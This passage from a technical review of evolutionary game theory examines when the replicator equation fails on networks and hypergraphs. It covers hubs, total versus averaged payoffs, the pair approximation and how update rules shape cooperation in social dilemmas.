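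In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T against a cooperator, with T between 1 and 2, and all other payoffs are 0. Players add up their payoffs over all links and use proportional imitation. Cooperators dominated the population over the whole range of T, while the replicator equation predicts full defection for every T above 1. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) report that more unequal degrees favour cooperation in all the common two-player dilemmas. In simulations by Roca and colleagues, however, the effect is clear in snowdrift games but weaker in stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas, and it fades under the Fermi rule as β decreases.

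To see how totals change the comparison, suppose that a share q of everyone's neighbours cooperate. A defector with k links earns kTq and a cooperator with k' links earns k'q, so the payoff gap is

π_D − π_C = q(kT − k')

A cooperator therefore earns more than a defector if it has more than T times as many links. With average payoffs, the defector would always earn q(T − 1) more.

This formula also gives defecting hubs a large advantage over their neighbours, but cooperating hubs come to earn more once their neighbours copy them. With T = 1.5, 100 links and half of the neighbours cooperating, a cooperating hub earns 50 and a defecting hub earns 75. A neighbour with four links earns at most 6, so neighbours of either hub tend to copy it. Once all of them have done so, the cooperating hub earns 100 and the defecting hub earns nothing. If the two hubs are linked, the defecting hub can then copy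 the cooperating one.

*Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) shows this in a simulation with T = 1.5. The last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 time steps. Its followers soon did the same, and the share of cooperators rose quickly. The replicator equation could not have predicted this rise from x, because a hub counts in x as one player like any other.

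### Averaged payoffs and costly links

Wu, Xu and Wang, in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, repeated the experiment with average payoffs and the same proportional imitation rule. Their network had 10,000 players with an average of four links each. Cooperators became very rare for T above 1.4. When they went back to total payoffs, cooperators again dominated the whole range. With average payoffs, hubs also did not make cooperation dominant under the Fermi rule or a rule under which players copy their most successful neighbour. A random network in which everyone had four links gave broadly similar results to the scale-free one.

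Szolnoki and colleagues varied the accounting gradually. For a player with total payoff P and k links, they used

αP + (1 − α)P/k

so that α = 1 gives totals and α = 0 gives averages. Cooperation declined steadily as α fell. At α = 0, cooperators practically died out for all T above 1.2, much as on networks where everyone has the same degree.

Hubs, however, mostly remained cooperators until α was very close to zero. A small α still matters because the formula multiplies a player's average payoff by αk + 1 − α, which at α = 0.01 is 1.99 for a hub with 100 links and 1.03 for a player with four. The hub's multiplier is almost twice as large, even though the payoffs are nearly pure averages. Hubs switched strategy much more often at small α than at large α, and Szolnoki and colleagues see this instability as the main reason the hubs failed to spread cooperation.

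Strategies also spread in a different direction. For α above 0, they spread mainly from well-connected players to others, but at α = 0 they spread from players with few links, probably because averages over fewer games vary more. If half of all players, chosen at random, cooperate, a defector with two links has a 1/4 chance that both neighbours cooperate, which gives it the maximum average payoff, T. A defector with 100 links almost never averages close to T.

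The difference between using total and average payoffs also depends on the network's density. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) studies how cooperation spreads when cooperators are initially rare. As the average degree rises, cooperation decreases with total payoffs and increases with average payoffs, so the results move closer together. Players with few connections matter much more for the spread of cooperation when payoffs are averaged than when they are totaled.

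Even when players add up their payoffs, hubs have an advantage only if playing is worthwhile. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda subtracts a cost h from every payoff in Santos and Pacheco's game. This doesn't change the replicator equation's predictions, because h cancels from every payoff difference. It also cancels if players average their payoffs or all have the same number of links. But a player with k links who adds up payoffs loses hk, so hubs lose the most.

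Masuda simulated 5,000 players with eight links on average. When h was below 0.24, scale-free networks favoured cooperation, as in the earlier work. At h = 0.3 they had more cooperators than a regular random network only for T up to 1.4, and at h = 0.6 only for T up to 1.1. At h = 1 they had no advantage. For h above about 2, players with few links earned the most and kept their initial strategies, some for more than 300,000 generations. About half of the population still cooperated after 5,000 generations, whatever the value of T, but cooperation was still slowly declining.

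The replicator equation gives the same prediction for every h, so it cannot match all of these simulations. Adding a constant to all payoffs is a useful check on any model with unequal degrees. If this changes the result, an equation that depends only on the usual payoff gap and x cannot describe the model.

### Hubs in groups of two and three

*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues) returns to hypergraphs but adds up each player's payoffs. Players belong to both pairs and groups of three and use the same strategy in all of them. The focal player picks a random member of one of its groups and applies the Fermi rule.

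In the nonlinear public goods game, the first cooperator in a group adds b to the pot, and each further cooperator adds δ times as much as the one before. All members share the pot equally, and each cooperator pays c. In the simulations on hypergraphs, δ is 0.5 for pairs, so a second cooperator adds less than the first. For groups of three, δ is 1.5, so each further cooperator adds more than the one before. On average, each of the 2,400 players belongs to six pairs and two groups of three.

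In a well-mixed population, the average payoff gap per game in favour of cooperators, divided by c, is

(3/4)[(b/2c)(1 − x/2) − 1] + (1/4)[(b/3c)(1 + x/2)² − 1]

where x is the share of cooperators. The replicator equation then predicts full defection when b/c is below 2.18 and full cooperation when it is above 2.67. In between, cooperators and defectors coexist, with 44% cooperators at b/c = 2.4. There is only one stable state for each value of b/c, so any positive starting share leads to the same result.

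Results on random regular hypergraphs, in which everyone belongs to exactly six pairs and two groups of three, closely matched this prediction. Llabrés and colleagues attribute the agreement to their update rule and warn against concluding that equal hyperdegrees always make a population behave as if it were well mixed. The rule is probably not the whole explanation, because copying a random group member did not restore the predicted threshold in the simulations of Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues. Another possible reason is that three quarters of the games in the study by Llabrés and colleagues are played in pairs, for which the deviation was also smallest in the Alvarez-Rodriguez simulations.

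On scale-free hypergraphs with exponents of 2.1, 2.5 and 3, cooperation began to spread at lower values of b/c. Some transitions were sudden, and for some values of b/c the population had several stable states, including up to two mixed ones alongside full defection or full cooperation. Llabrés and colleagues attribute this to hubs, which tend to gather players with the same strategy around them, so that a player's chance of meeting a cooperator is no longer x. Similarly, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, find that unequal degrees on ordinary networks can make a prisoner's dilemma behave like a coordination game at the population level.

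The number of mixed states is less certain than the shift in the transition. To find these states, Llabrés and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each of ten starting shares on each of ten hypergraphs. They combined the runs that had not reached full cooperation or full defection and looked for peaks in the distribution of x. If they combined runs from different hypergraphs, two peaks could appear even if no single hypergraph had two mixed states, because runs could settle at different levels on different hypergraphs.

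The initial position of cooperators mattered too. With an exponent of 2.1 and 5% cooperators at the start, full cooperation appeared at much lower values of b/c when the cooperators were hubs. When they were the least connected players, it appeared at higher values than in a well-mixed population. Both cases have the same initial condition in the replicator equation, x = 0.05.

An example shows how much this depends on how payoffs are counted. Let b = 2.4 and c = 1, and suppose a cooperating hub belongs to 60 pairs and 20 groups of three in which everyone else defects. It earns 0.2 in each pair and −0.2 in each group of three. One of its defecting neighbours earns 1.2 from its pair with the hub and belongs to three other groups that contain only defectors. The copying probabilities use the Fermi rule with β = 1.

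| | Payoffs added up | Payoffs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hub | 8 | 0.1 |
| Defecting neighbour in four groups | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Neighbour copies hub | 0.999 | 0.45 |
| Hub copies neighbour | 0.001 | 0.55 |

When players compare total payoffs, a defecting neighbour that compares itself with the cooperating hub almost always adopts cooperation. If they compare average payoffs instead, the hub is slightly more likely to adopt defection than the neighbour is to adopt cooperation.

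Llabrés and colleagues also varied the correlation ξ between a player's number of pairs and its number of groups of three. At ξ = 1, the players in the most pairs are also in the most groups of three, and at ξ = −1 they are in the fewest. The derivation above concerns a different correlation, between the hyperdegrees of different players in the same group.

The simulations started with 5% cooperators on hubs, and the threshold was the lowest b/c at which a stable state had more than 80% cooperators. For a well-mixed population, the equation gives a threshold of 2.58. On scale-free hypergraphs, the measured threshold changed little for negative ξ and fell as ξ rose above zero, most strongly when hyperdegrees were most unequal. It was lower than on random regular hypergraphs at every ξ. A simple explanation is that payoffs add up over all of a player's games. Suppose one player is in 20 pairs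 and another is in two, and one of them is also in eight groups of three while the other is in one. If the player with 20 pairs is in the eight groups, it plays 28 games and the other plays 3. If it is in only one group, they play 21 and 10, and the hub has much less of an advantage.

### Equal hyperdegrees with different overlap

The arrangement of groups can matter even when every player belongs to the same number of them. In *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025) study 1,500 players who each belong to four pairs and two groups of three. They vary the overlap, the share of pairs whose members also meet in a group of three. They lower it by swapping partners between pairs, which leaves each player's number of groups unchanged.

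Each player has one strategy for pairs and another for groups of three, and adds up its payoffs from both. Under the Fermi rule, a focal player who copies a model's strategy takes it from the other kind of group with a probability that Sadekar and colleagues call p_switch. For example, the player may start to cooperate in pairs because the model cooperates in groups of three.

In one set of simulations, a player in a group of three with exactly one other cooperator earned 0.1 more by cooperating than by defecting. When p_switch was 0.3, cooperation was low and overlap had no effect. When p_switch was 0.6, an overlap above 0.7 raised cooperation. When p_switch was 0.9, cooperation rose with overlap over almost the whole range, and everyone cooperated when overlap was above 0.9.

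All players in these hypergraphs have statistically equivalent positions at any overlap, but overlap still mattered when strategies spread between the two kinds of group. Node indistinguishability therefore does not guarantee that x and the average payoffs are enough to predict the result. The evidence is indirect for players with a single strategy, because overlap did not matter without this spread. Sadekar and colleagues leave unequal hyperdegrees and their correlations to future work.

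### Why the findings on hubs disagree

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues find that hubs make cooperation harder, while Llabrés and colleagues find that hubs make it easier. The table lists these results alongside those of the other studies of hubs.

| Study | Payoffs | Copying rule | Structure | Effect of hubs on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and Pacheco | Added up | Proportional | Scale-free network | Strongly positive |
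| Wu and colleagues | Averaged | Proportional, Fermi, best neighbour | Scale-free network | No clear advantage |
| Masuda | Added up, with a cost per link | Proportional | Scale-free network | Positive only if the cost is small |
| Burgio and colleagues | Added up | Fermi | Networks with hubs, pairs and groups of three | Positive |
| Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues | Averaged | Proportional, best-paid member | Scale-free hypergraph | Negative |
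| Llabrés and colleagues | Added up | Fermi | Scale-free hypergraph | Positive |

The results line up best with how each study counts payoffs. Hubs help in every study that adds up payoffs, unless links are too costly, and they do not help in either study that averages them. The copying rule fits less well, because under both proportional imitation and the Fermi rule, hubs help in some studies and not in others. Group play does not explain the disagreement either, because Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues included groups of two, for which a hypergraph is an ordinary network.

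Averaging explains why hubs lose their advantage, but not why they would reduce cooperation. That effect depends on which hypergraphs they are compared with. In the sparse uniform hypergraphs of Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, clusters of cooperators had already lowered the threshold, so there was extra cooperation for hubs to reduce. There was little extra cooperation in the random regular hypergraphs of Llabrés and colleagues, which followed the replicator equation closely.

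In their hypergraphs, both teams keep the average number of groups per player fixed as inequality rises, at 6.9 and 8, and go down to exponents of about 2. But Llabrés and colleagues mix pairs with groups of three, while each hypergraph of Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues has groups of only one size. Neither study covers the strong clustering of real contact networks, where a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, finds that in such networks clusters of cooperators can sustain cooperation better than the most connected players do, and that unequal degrees can even hinder cooperation.

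The games also differ. Roca and colleagues argue that a cooperating hub has a reliable advantage only if a cooperator gains from every extra neighbour, even one who defects. In the linear public goods game with r below 1, a cooperator loses 1 − r in every group where everyone else defects. At r = 0.8 in groups of three, extra groups raise its total payoff only if more than one in eight of its co-members cooperate. In Llabrés and colleagues' game, a lone cooperator with the average mix of pairs and groups of three earns a positive total payoff once b/c is above 2.18, so having more groups helps it from the start.

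Neither team compared average payoffs with total payoffs on the same scale-free hypergraph, with the same game and copying rule, which would separate these explanations. Wu and colleagues and Szolnoki and colleagues made this comparison on networks, and their results suggest that hubs would help cooperation more with totals. If hubs still raised the threshold in the linear game with totals, the cause would have to be the game or the structure of the hypergraph. Shuffling the members of groups while keeping each player's hyperdegree fixed would show how much of the effect comes from the hubs themselves and how much from who shares groups with them.

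## Why do sparse networks depart from the equation?

The replicator equation can fail even when every player has the same number of neighbours. Because players copy their neighbours, cooperators end up with more cooperators around them than x_C implies, and defectors with fewer. This clustering is strong when players have few neighbours, and it persists however large the population is. Whether it helps cooperation depends on the game and the update rule.

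### How copying makes neighbours alike

In a very large random regular network, each player has k neighbours and the links are otherwise random. Suppose for now that payoffs do not matter and each focal player copies a random neighbour. Let x be the share of cooperators in the population, q_C their share among a cooperator's neighbours, and q_D their share among a defector's neighbours.

When a defector copies a cooperating neighbour, the link between them stops being mixed. The player's other k − 1 links change too. On average, (k − 1)q_D of them lead to cooperators and stop being mixed, while (k − 1)(1 − q_D) lead to defectors and become mixed. The number of mixed links therefore changes by

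−1 + (k − 1)(1 − 2q_D)

When a cooperator copies a defector, it changes by −1 + (k − 1)(2q_C − 1). Without payoffs, both kinds of switch are equally common, so the number of mixed links settles where the two changes add up to zero. This gives

q_C − q_D = 1/(k − 1)

for every value of x. A random neighbour of a random player cooperates with probability x, so

q_C = x + (1 − x)/(k − 1)

q_D = x − x/(k − 1)

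In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) derive the same values for any number of strategies. If half the population cooperates and everyone has four neighbours, cooperators make up two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours but only one third of a defector's. With 100 neighbours, the shares are 50.5% and 49.5%. The effect is most striking for rare strategies. If only 1% of players cooperate and everyone has four neighbours, a third of a cooperator's neighbours still cooperate.

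This calculation uses the pair approximation, which treats the defector's other neighbours as typical neighbours of a defector, even though we know that one neighbour cooperates. The approximation assumes that once we know a player's strategy, knowing the strategy of one of its neighbours doesn't help us predict another's. Without such an assumption, called a closure, the equations for pairs contain the frequencies of triples, the equations for triples contain those of chains of four, and so on.

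The closure strictly applies only to an infinite network without loops. In a triangle, a player's two neighbours can copy each other directly. Large random regular networks have few short loops, so the approximation works well on them, but square lattices have many. The method also needs k > 2. On a ring, where k = 2, the formula would give q_C = 1 and q_D = 0.

### Who compares with whom

In the donation game, a cooperator now earns bq_C − c per link and a defector earns bq_D. With k = 4, b = 7 and c = 1, cooperators earn on average 7/3 − 1 = 1.33 more per link at every value of x. Whether cooperation spreads depends on the payoffs of the players who compete with each other, so this average advantage does not guarantee that it will. The average includes cooperators deep inside a cluster, whose neighbours all cooperate already.

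Under pairwise comparison, a focal player compares itself with one random neighbour and applies the Fermi rule. A switch can happen only across a mixed link, so we need the payoffs at its two ends. If players add up their payoffs over k links, the averages are

cooperator: −kc + (k − 1)bq_C

defector: b + (k − 1)bq_D

Since q_C − q_D = 1/(k − 1), clustering gives the cooperator an extra b from its neighbors. The defector gains the same b by exploiting this cooperator, so the two benefits cancel. The cooperator therefore earns kc less than the defector, and defectors win for any b.

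Death-birth updating avoids this direct exploitation. A random player dies, or gives up its strategy, and one of its neighbours fills the place with probability proportional to fitness. The neighbours have all played the player being replaced, but usually not each other. A cooperating neighbour therefore keeps the gain of b from clustering, and its payoff exceeds a defecting neighbour's by b − kc, so cooperation spreads if b/c is above k.

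Ohtsuki and Nowak also study a rule that they call imitation updating, which is not the same as proportional imitation. The focal player chooses among its own strategy and those of all its neighbours, again with probabilities proportional to fitness. This rule combines both comparisons. Those between neighbours have a payoff gap of b − kc, and those between the focal player and a neighbour have a gap of −kc. Averaged over all neighbourhoods, they count with weights k and 2:

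k(b − kc) + 2(−kc) = k[b − (k + 2)c]

Cooperation therefore spreads if b/c is above k + 2.

### The replicator equation with changed payoffs

Ohtsuki and Nowak obtain these thresholds from a more general equation. They assume weak selection, with fitness 1 − w + w × payoff and a very small w. Clusters then form much faster than x changes, so at each moment q_C and q_D have the values given above. For any number of strategies, the result is

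dx_i/dt = x_i [Σ x_j(π_ij + b_ij) − π̄]

where π_ij is what a player using strategy i earns against one using strategy j. This is the replicator equation again, with b_ij added to each payoff. The added term depends on the update rule:

death-birth: b_ij = [(k + 1)π_ii + π_ij − π_ji − (k + 1)π_jj] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

imitation: b_ij = [(k + 3)π_ii + 3π_ij − 3π_ji − (k + 3)π_jj] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)]

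pairwise comparison: b_ij = [π_ii + π_ij − π_ji − π_jj] / (k − 2)

The terms π_ii and π_jj reflect clustering, because players often meet others who use the same strategy. The terms π_ij and π_ji reflect direct competition, because a strategy benefits when it earns more against its rival than the rival earns against it. Clustering has more weight than direct competition under death-birth and imitation updating, and equal weight under pairwise comparison. One strategy gains exactly what the other loses (b_ij = −b_ji), so the population average π̄ stays the same.

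In the donation game with b = 7 and c = 1, the four payoffs are 6, −1, 7 and 0. For imitation updating and k = 4, the added term for a cooperator who meets a defector is

(7 × 6 + 3 × (−1) − 3 × 7 − 0)/(7 × 2) = 18/14 = 1.29

With two strategies, the payoff gap in the replicator equation changes by exactly this amount, from −1 to 0.29. Cooperators win because b/c = 7 is above k + 2 = 6. The table gives the gap in favour of cooperators for larger numbers of neighbours and for the other rules.

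| Update rule | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 100 | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 1.20 | −0.34 | −0.69 | −0.94 | −1 |
| Imitation | 0.29 | −0.48 | −0.72 | −0.94 | −1 |
| Pairwise comparison | −2.00 | −1.25 | −1.11 | −1.02 | −1 |

For large k, b_ij is close to (π_ii − π_jj)/k under death-birth and imitation updating, and close to (π_ii + π_ij − π_ji − π_jj)/k under pairwise comparison. Doubling the number of neighbours therefore roughly halves the correction, so adding connections restores the replicator equation, at least under weak selection. How many connections are enough depends on the game, because the correction must be small compared with the original payoff gap. With b/c = 50, for example, the equation still predicts the wrong winner under death-birth updating when everyone has 40 neighbours.

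(The table does not compare speeds, because Ohtsuki and Nowak leave out a constant factor that depends on k and the update rule.)

The thresholds k and k + 2 also held in earlier simulations by Ohtsuki and others on random and scale-free networks, where k is the average degree. Ohtsuki and Nowak conjecture that their equation extends to many such networks, though they cannot prove it.

### The public goods game in pairs

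The public goods game in groups of two is a donation game with b = r and c = 1 − r. Death-birth updating therefore favours cooperation above r = k/(k + 1), and imitation updating above r = (k + 2)/(k + 3). For k = 7, these thresholds are 0.875 and 0.9. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold is r = 1, as in a well-mixed population.

This makes the simulations of Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues harder to explain, because cooperators survived below r = 1 even in groups of two, where players compare themselves with one neighbour, as under pairwise comparison. The calculation for mixed links suggests a possible explanation. If q_C − q_D were larger than 1/(k − 1), cooperators would gain more from clustering than they lose to the defector at the other end of the link. The difference is exactly 1/(k − 1) when players copy without regard to payoffs, but under proportional imitation every switch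 depends on payoffs, which may produce tighter clusters. Differences in hyperdegree could also contribute.

### Changes in the type of game

In the donation game, the correction changes only which strategy wins, but in other games it can change the number of stable states. Ohtsuki and Nowak give two prisoner's dilemmas on a network with k = 3 and death-birth updating.

| Payoffs (CC, CD, DC, DD) | Well-mixed gap | Gap on the network | Result on the network |
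|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 8, 1 | −1 − 2x | 1 − 2x | Coexistence at x = 1/2 |
| 15, 0, 16, 8 | 7x − 8 | 7x − 5 | Two stable end states, separated by x = 5/7 |

The replicator equation predicts full defection in both games. On the network, the first behaves like a snowdrift game and the second like a stag hunt.

Coordination games can also end differently on a network. Suppose A earns 2.75 against A and 0 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 2 against B. In a well-mixed population, A takes over if it starts above 53%. With k = 3 and death-birth updating, b_AB is 0.5 and the threshold falls to 40%. If 45% of the population starts with A, the replicator equation therefore predicts that everyone will end up using B, but on the network everyone ends up using A.

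With three strategies, the network can change whether a population settles down. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's rock-paper-scissors example, the shares spiral outwards in a well-mixed population until two strategies are almost gone. On a network with k = 3, they spiral into a stable mixture under death-birth and imitation updating, but still spiral outwards under birth-death updating. Birth-death updating, which is the Moran process except that the offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent, has the same b_ij as pairwise comparison. If the game is zero-sum, every b_ij is a constant multiple of π_ij, so the network changes only how fast the shares move.

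### When clusters hurt cooperation

Hauert and Doebeli (2004), in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*, challenged the idea that structure generally helps cooperation. They studied snowdrift games in which a cooperator earns S = 2 − T against a defector, who earns T. For T between 1 and 2, the replicator equation predicts a stable cooperator share of 2 − T. On lattices, the share was higher than this only for low T, and cooperators died out when T was high enough.

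Hauert's tutorial on EvoLudo, a website of interactive simulations, shows that cooperators cluster differently in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they survive in compact blocks, where they mostly meet each other. In the snowdrift game, players do best by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so cooperators form thin threads and small isolated groups, which give many defectors a cooperator to exploit.

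Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation reproduces part of this result. Under pairwise comparison, the correction in favour of cooperators is (3 − 2T)/(k − 2), which is positive below T = 1.5 and negative above it for every k. With eight neighbours, the network lowers the stable share of cooperators from 20% to 10% at T = 1.8, and from 10% to zero at T = 1.9. But under death-birth and imitation updating, the network always increases cooperation in the snowdrift game.

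The predicted location of the crossover is less accurate. Roca and colleagues reran the snowdrift game with proportional imitation on a square lattice with eight neighbours per player, and found that the lattice began to reduce cooperation at about T = 1.15. When players instead copied their best-paid neighbour with certainty, the crossover was at about T = 1.7. Nowak and May had used this second rule in their 1992 study, which found that lattices strongly promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Roca and colleagues conclude that the apparent contradiction between the two studies came from the update rules. With the same rule, the lattice affected both games in similar ways as T varied.

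They then studied the full range of two-player games described by S and T, with 10,000 players who each had 4, 6 or 8 neighbours. Under proportional imitation, network structure increased cooperation in stag hunts, decreased it in snowdrift games and hardly changed it in prisoner's dilemmas. On random regular networks these effects were weak and shrank as players got more neighbours, which is consistent with a correction of order 1/k.

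The effects were much stronger on lattices with six or eight neighbours. These lattices contain triangles, while the lattice with four neighbours contains none and gave almost the same results as a random network. Adding neighbours can therefore make the replicator equation less accurate if the new links create triangles.

Clusters have opposite effects in the two games because the games' mixed rest points differ in stability. Suppose x is at the rest point but some neighbourhoods contain more cooperators than average. In a stag hunt, cooperating has the higher payoff in those neighbourhoods, so nearby defectors switch and the cluster grows. In a snowdrift game, defecting has the higher payoff there, so cooperators switch and the cluster shrinks.

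In one of their stag hunts, x is a misleading guide to the outcome. With S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, the replicator equation has an unstable rest point at 65% cooperators, so a population that starts at 50% should end in full defection. On a lattice with eight neighbours and proportional imitation, scattered cooperators disappeared at first, but the remaining clusters grew until everyone cooperated. The weak-selection correction for pairwise comparison would make the prediction worse, because it moves the unstable rest point up to 70%. This example has both triangles and strong selection, which Ohtsuki and Nowak's assumptions exclude, so we can't tell from it which of them is responsible.

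Under weak selection, the correction for pairwise comparison depends only on S − T, so it is the same in a stag hunt and a snowdrift game with equal S − T. Simulations under strong selection show opposite effects in these games. When Roca and colleagues weakened selection on a lattice by lowering the Fermi rule's β from 10 to 0.01, the effects became smaller and more alike. Weak-selection results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when payoffs strongly affect imitation.

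The benefit of extra connections also depends on the update rule. When players always copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, random regular networks affected stag hunts and snowdrift games more at k = 8 than at k = 4. When players instead chose the best response to their neighbours' current strategies, most networks gave nearly the same result as a well-mixed population.

### Games that change from link to link

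Betz and colleagues test the pair approximation beyond weak selection. Each link in their model is either rich or depleted, and this state determines which game its two players play. In the rich state, the payoffs are 3, 0, 4 and 2 (in the same order as above), so defection is always better. In the depleted state, they are 5, 1, 3 and 0, so cooperation is always better. Each strategy creates conditions that favour the other, because links between cooperators tend to become rich and links between defectors tend to become depleted.

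Each step updates a random player's links with probability ω and otherwise updates a strategy. Players average their payoffs over their neighbours and use the Fermi rule. The mean-field approximation consists of the equation for x and three more equations for the states of the links, so it accounts for the changing games but not for any similarity between neighbours.

Betz and colleagues simulated a complete network of 1,000 players and three sparse networks of 10,000 players each: a random regular network with ten neighbours per player, another with four, and a square lattice with four. The table shows cases where the mean-field prediction failed on sparse networks.

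| Parameters | Mean-field prediction | Complete network | Random, k = 10 | Random, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 0.7, β = 5 | Full defection or full cooperation, depending on the start | As predicted | Cooperation rises from every start | Moves towards an intermediate level |
| ω = 0.05, β = 5 | Lasting oscillations between nearly full cooperation and nearly full defection | One strategy takes over after at most one cycle | Oscillations die down | Oscillations die down, at about 57% cooperation |
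| ω = 0.15, β = 4 | Lasting oscillations | As predicted | Oscillations die down | Oscillations die down |

In the first row, the mean-field approximation predicts that cooperators die out if they start at 20% or less. With ten neighbours per player, they spread even from 1%.

The pair approximation gets most of this right. It predicts the loss of bistability for both ten and four neighbours, and the final level of about 57% in the second row. Its main error is at ten neighbours in that row, where it predicts oscillations that grow and then persist. Over the first couple of cycles, these are close to the simulated oscillations, while the mean-field ones are much larger and slower. When both approximations predicted a stable mixture, the pair approximation was again closer to the simulations on sparse networks.

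The pair approximation uses only the number of neighbours, so it gives identical predictions for the square lattice and the random network with four neighbours. In the bistable case, these predictions were less accurate on the lattice, which has many short loops. Even on the random network, the simulated population changed more slowly than predicted.

The predictions fail for the complete network in the second row for a different reason. Everyone is connected to everyone, so the pair and mean-field approximations agree, but both are wrong because the population is too small. The predicted oscillations pass so close to x = 0 and x = 1 that, with only 1,000 players, chance eliminates one strategy. In the third row, the oscillations stay further from 0 and 1, and both strategies survived for as long as the simulation ran.

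### How many groups to consult

In groups, too, it matters whether the players who compete have just played each other. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* studies regular hypergraphs, on which every player belongs to k groups of g players. The focal player picks s of its groups and n other members of each, then copies one of these sn players with probability proportional to fitness. Under weak selection, the update rule affects the outcome only through

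D = (sn − n)/(sn − 1)

which is the probability that two of the consulted players, picked at random, come from different groups. The paper calls D information diversity. It counts cooperation as favoured if cooperators who start with a given share are more likely to take over than defectors who start with the same share. For the linear public goods game, its threshold, rewritten for the reduced synergy factor, is

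r = 1 − (g − 1)/[k(g − 1) + 1 + (1/D − 1)(k − 1)(g − 1)]

and r = 1 when D = 0. The table uses k = 6 and g = 4, the values in most of the paper's simulations.

| Groups consulted (s) | Players per group (n) | D | Threshold r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |

With six consulted players, the threshold can therefore be 0.90, 0.87 or 0.84, depending on whether they come from two, three or six groups. Consulting one player in each of two groups already gives the lowest threshold. If all consulted players come from the same group, they have just shared a pot, and the advantage defectors gained from it cancels the benefit of clustering. For groups of two with D = 1, the formula gives r = k/(k + 1), the death-birth threshold found above.

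The threshold is never more than 1/k below 1, so this correction also disappears as players join more groups. If players also consider their own payoff, D falls to (sn − n)/(sn + 1) and cooperation becomes harder. Consulting one random member of one group then amounts to pairwise comparison, for which the threshold is again r = 1. This supports Llabrés and colleagues' view that random regular hypergraphs matched the replicator equation because of their update rule, although their game was nonlinear.

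Players also consulted a single group in the simulations of Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, but Wei and colleagues found that cooperators survived down to about r = 0.81 in groups of three. Weak selection therefore does not explain this departure from the replicator equation. The remaining possible explanations are strong selection, unequal hyperdegrees, and the use of survival as the criterion, which is less demanding because cooperators can survive without being the more likely strategy to take over.

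The framework's simulations also covered groups of unequal size. On a hypergraph with six groups per player and six members per group on average, consulting two players in each of two groups instead of two players in one group lowered the threshold by 11.6%, close to the 11.5% given by the formula for groups of equal size. Higher D also lowered the threshold on hypergraphs built from data on US Senate committees and drug classifications.

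As with pairs, structure does not always help cooperation. In a multiplayer snowdrift game, everyone in the group benefits if at least one member cooperates, and the cooperators share the cost. When D was low, cooperation required a larger benefit on the regular hypergraphs than in a population where every possible group plays. Raising D could reverse this without changing the groups or the game.

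### Number of neighbours and stability against newcomers

A strategy that is stable in a well-mixed population may not be stable on a sparse network. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) calculates when a strategy used by almost everyone can resist a few players with other strategies, using birth-death updating on random regular networks, weak selection and the pair approximation. The common strategy counts as stable only if its users earn more on average than the newcomers and each newcomer strategy is less likely to take over than it would be by chance.

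The result can depend on k even with two strategies. Suppose that A earns 4 against A and 0 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 2 against B. Under the replicator equation, a population in which everyone uses B is stable, because a rare A player earns 0 while the others earn 2. In a very large network, Dubey and Chakraborty's formula for the second test gives

3(k + 1) − 2(2k − 1) < 0

or k > 5. With five or fewer neighbours per player, B therefore fails the test. The replicator equation still correctly gives the direction of change when A is rare, but it contains no chance events. In a finite population, a few A players may by luck become numerous enough to have the advantage, and on a sparse network they need fewer players to reach that point.

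Dubey and Chakraborty evaluate their formulas for three strategies with 11 to 200 players, including ten newcomers, and every k from 3 upwards. In a coordination game, all three strategies are stable in a large well-mixed population, but below a critical number of neighbours, only the strategy that earns the most against itself remains stable. In an extended hawk-dove game, the "bourgeois" strategy of fighting for a resource one owns and yielding otherwise is stable in a well-mixed population but not on a sparse network.

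Rock-paper-scissors shows the opposite effect. No single strategy is stable in a well-mixed population, but on a sparse network one strategy can be, if it earns more against itself than the other two do. This result is less certain because it depends on the test of average payoffs. In the donation game with b = 7, c = 1 and k = 4, defectors fail that test because clustered cooperators earn more on average. But the share of defectors tends to grow under birth-death updating, because defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators next to them.

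## Which larger sets of equations restore accuracy?

When x alone cannot predict what a structured population will do, the general remedy is to track separately what x averages out. The pair approximation uses variables for pairs of neighbours, and Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues use separate variables for players with different hyperdegrees. Equations can also track each community, each player or each possible make-up of a group. The table lists the number of variables for two strategies, using the example of 1,000 players in ten communities who play in groups of three.

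| What the equations follow | Number of variables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 1 | 1 |
| Each community | One per community | 10 |
| Each player | One per player | 1,000 |
| The make-up of groups | The group size g | 3 |
| Every combination of strategies | 2^N − 1 | About 10^301 |

Only the equations in the last row describe a random imitation process exactly. The others are approximations, and extra variables make them more accurate only if those variables describe whatever caused the error.

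### Two separate communities

Suppose a population consists of two equally large, well-mixed communities, and nobody copies anyone from the other community. They play the public goods game with r = 1.2, so cooperators earn G = 0.2 more everywhere. If x_1 and x_2 are the shares of cooperators within the communities, each follows its own replicator equation:

dx_1/dt = G x_1(1 − x_1)

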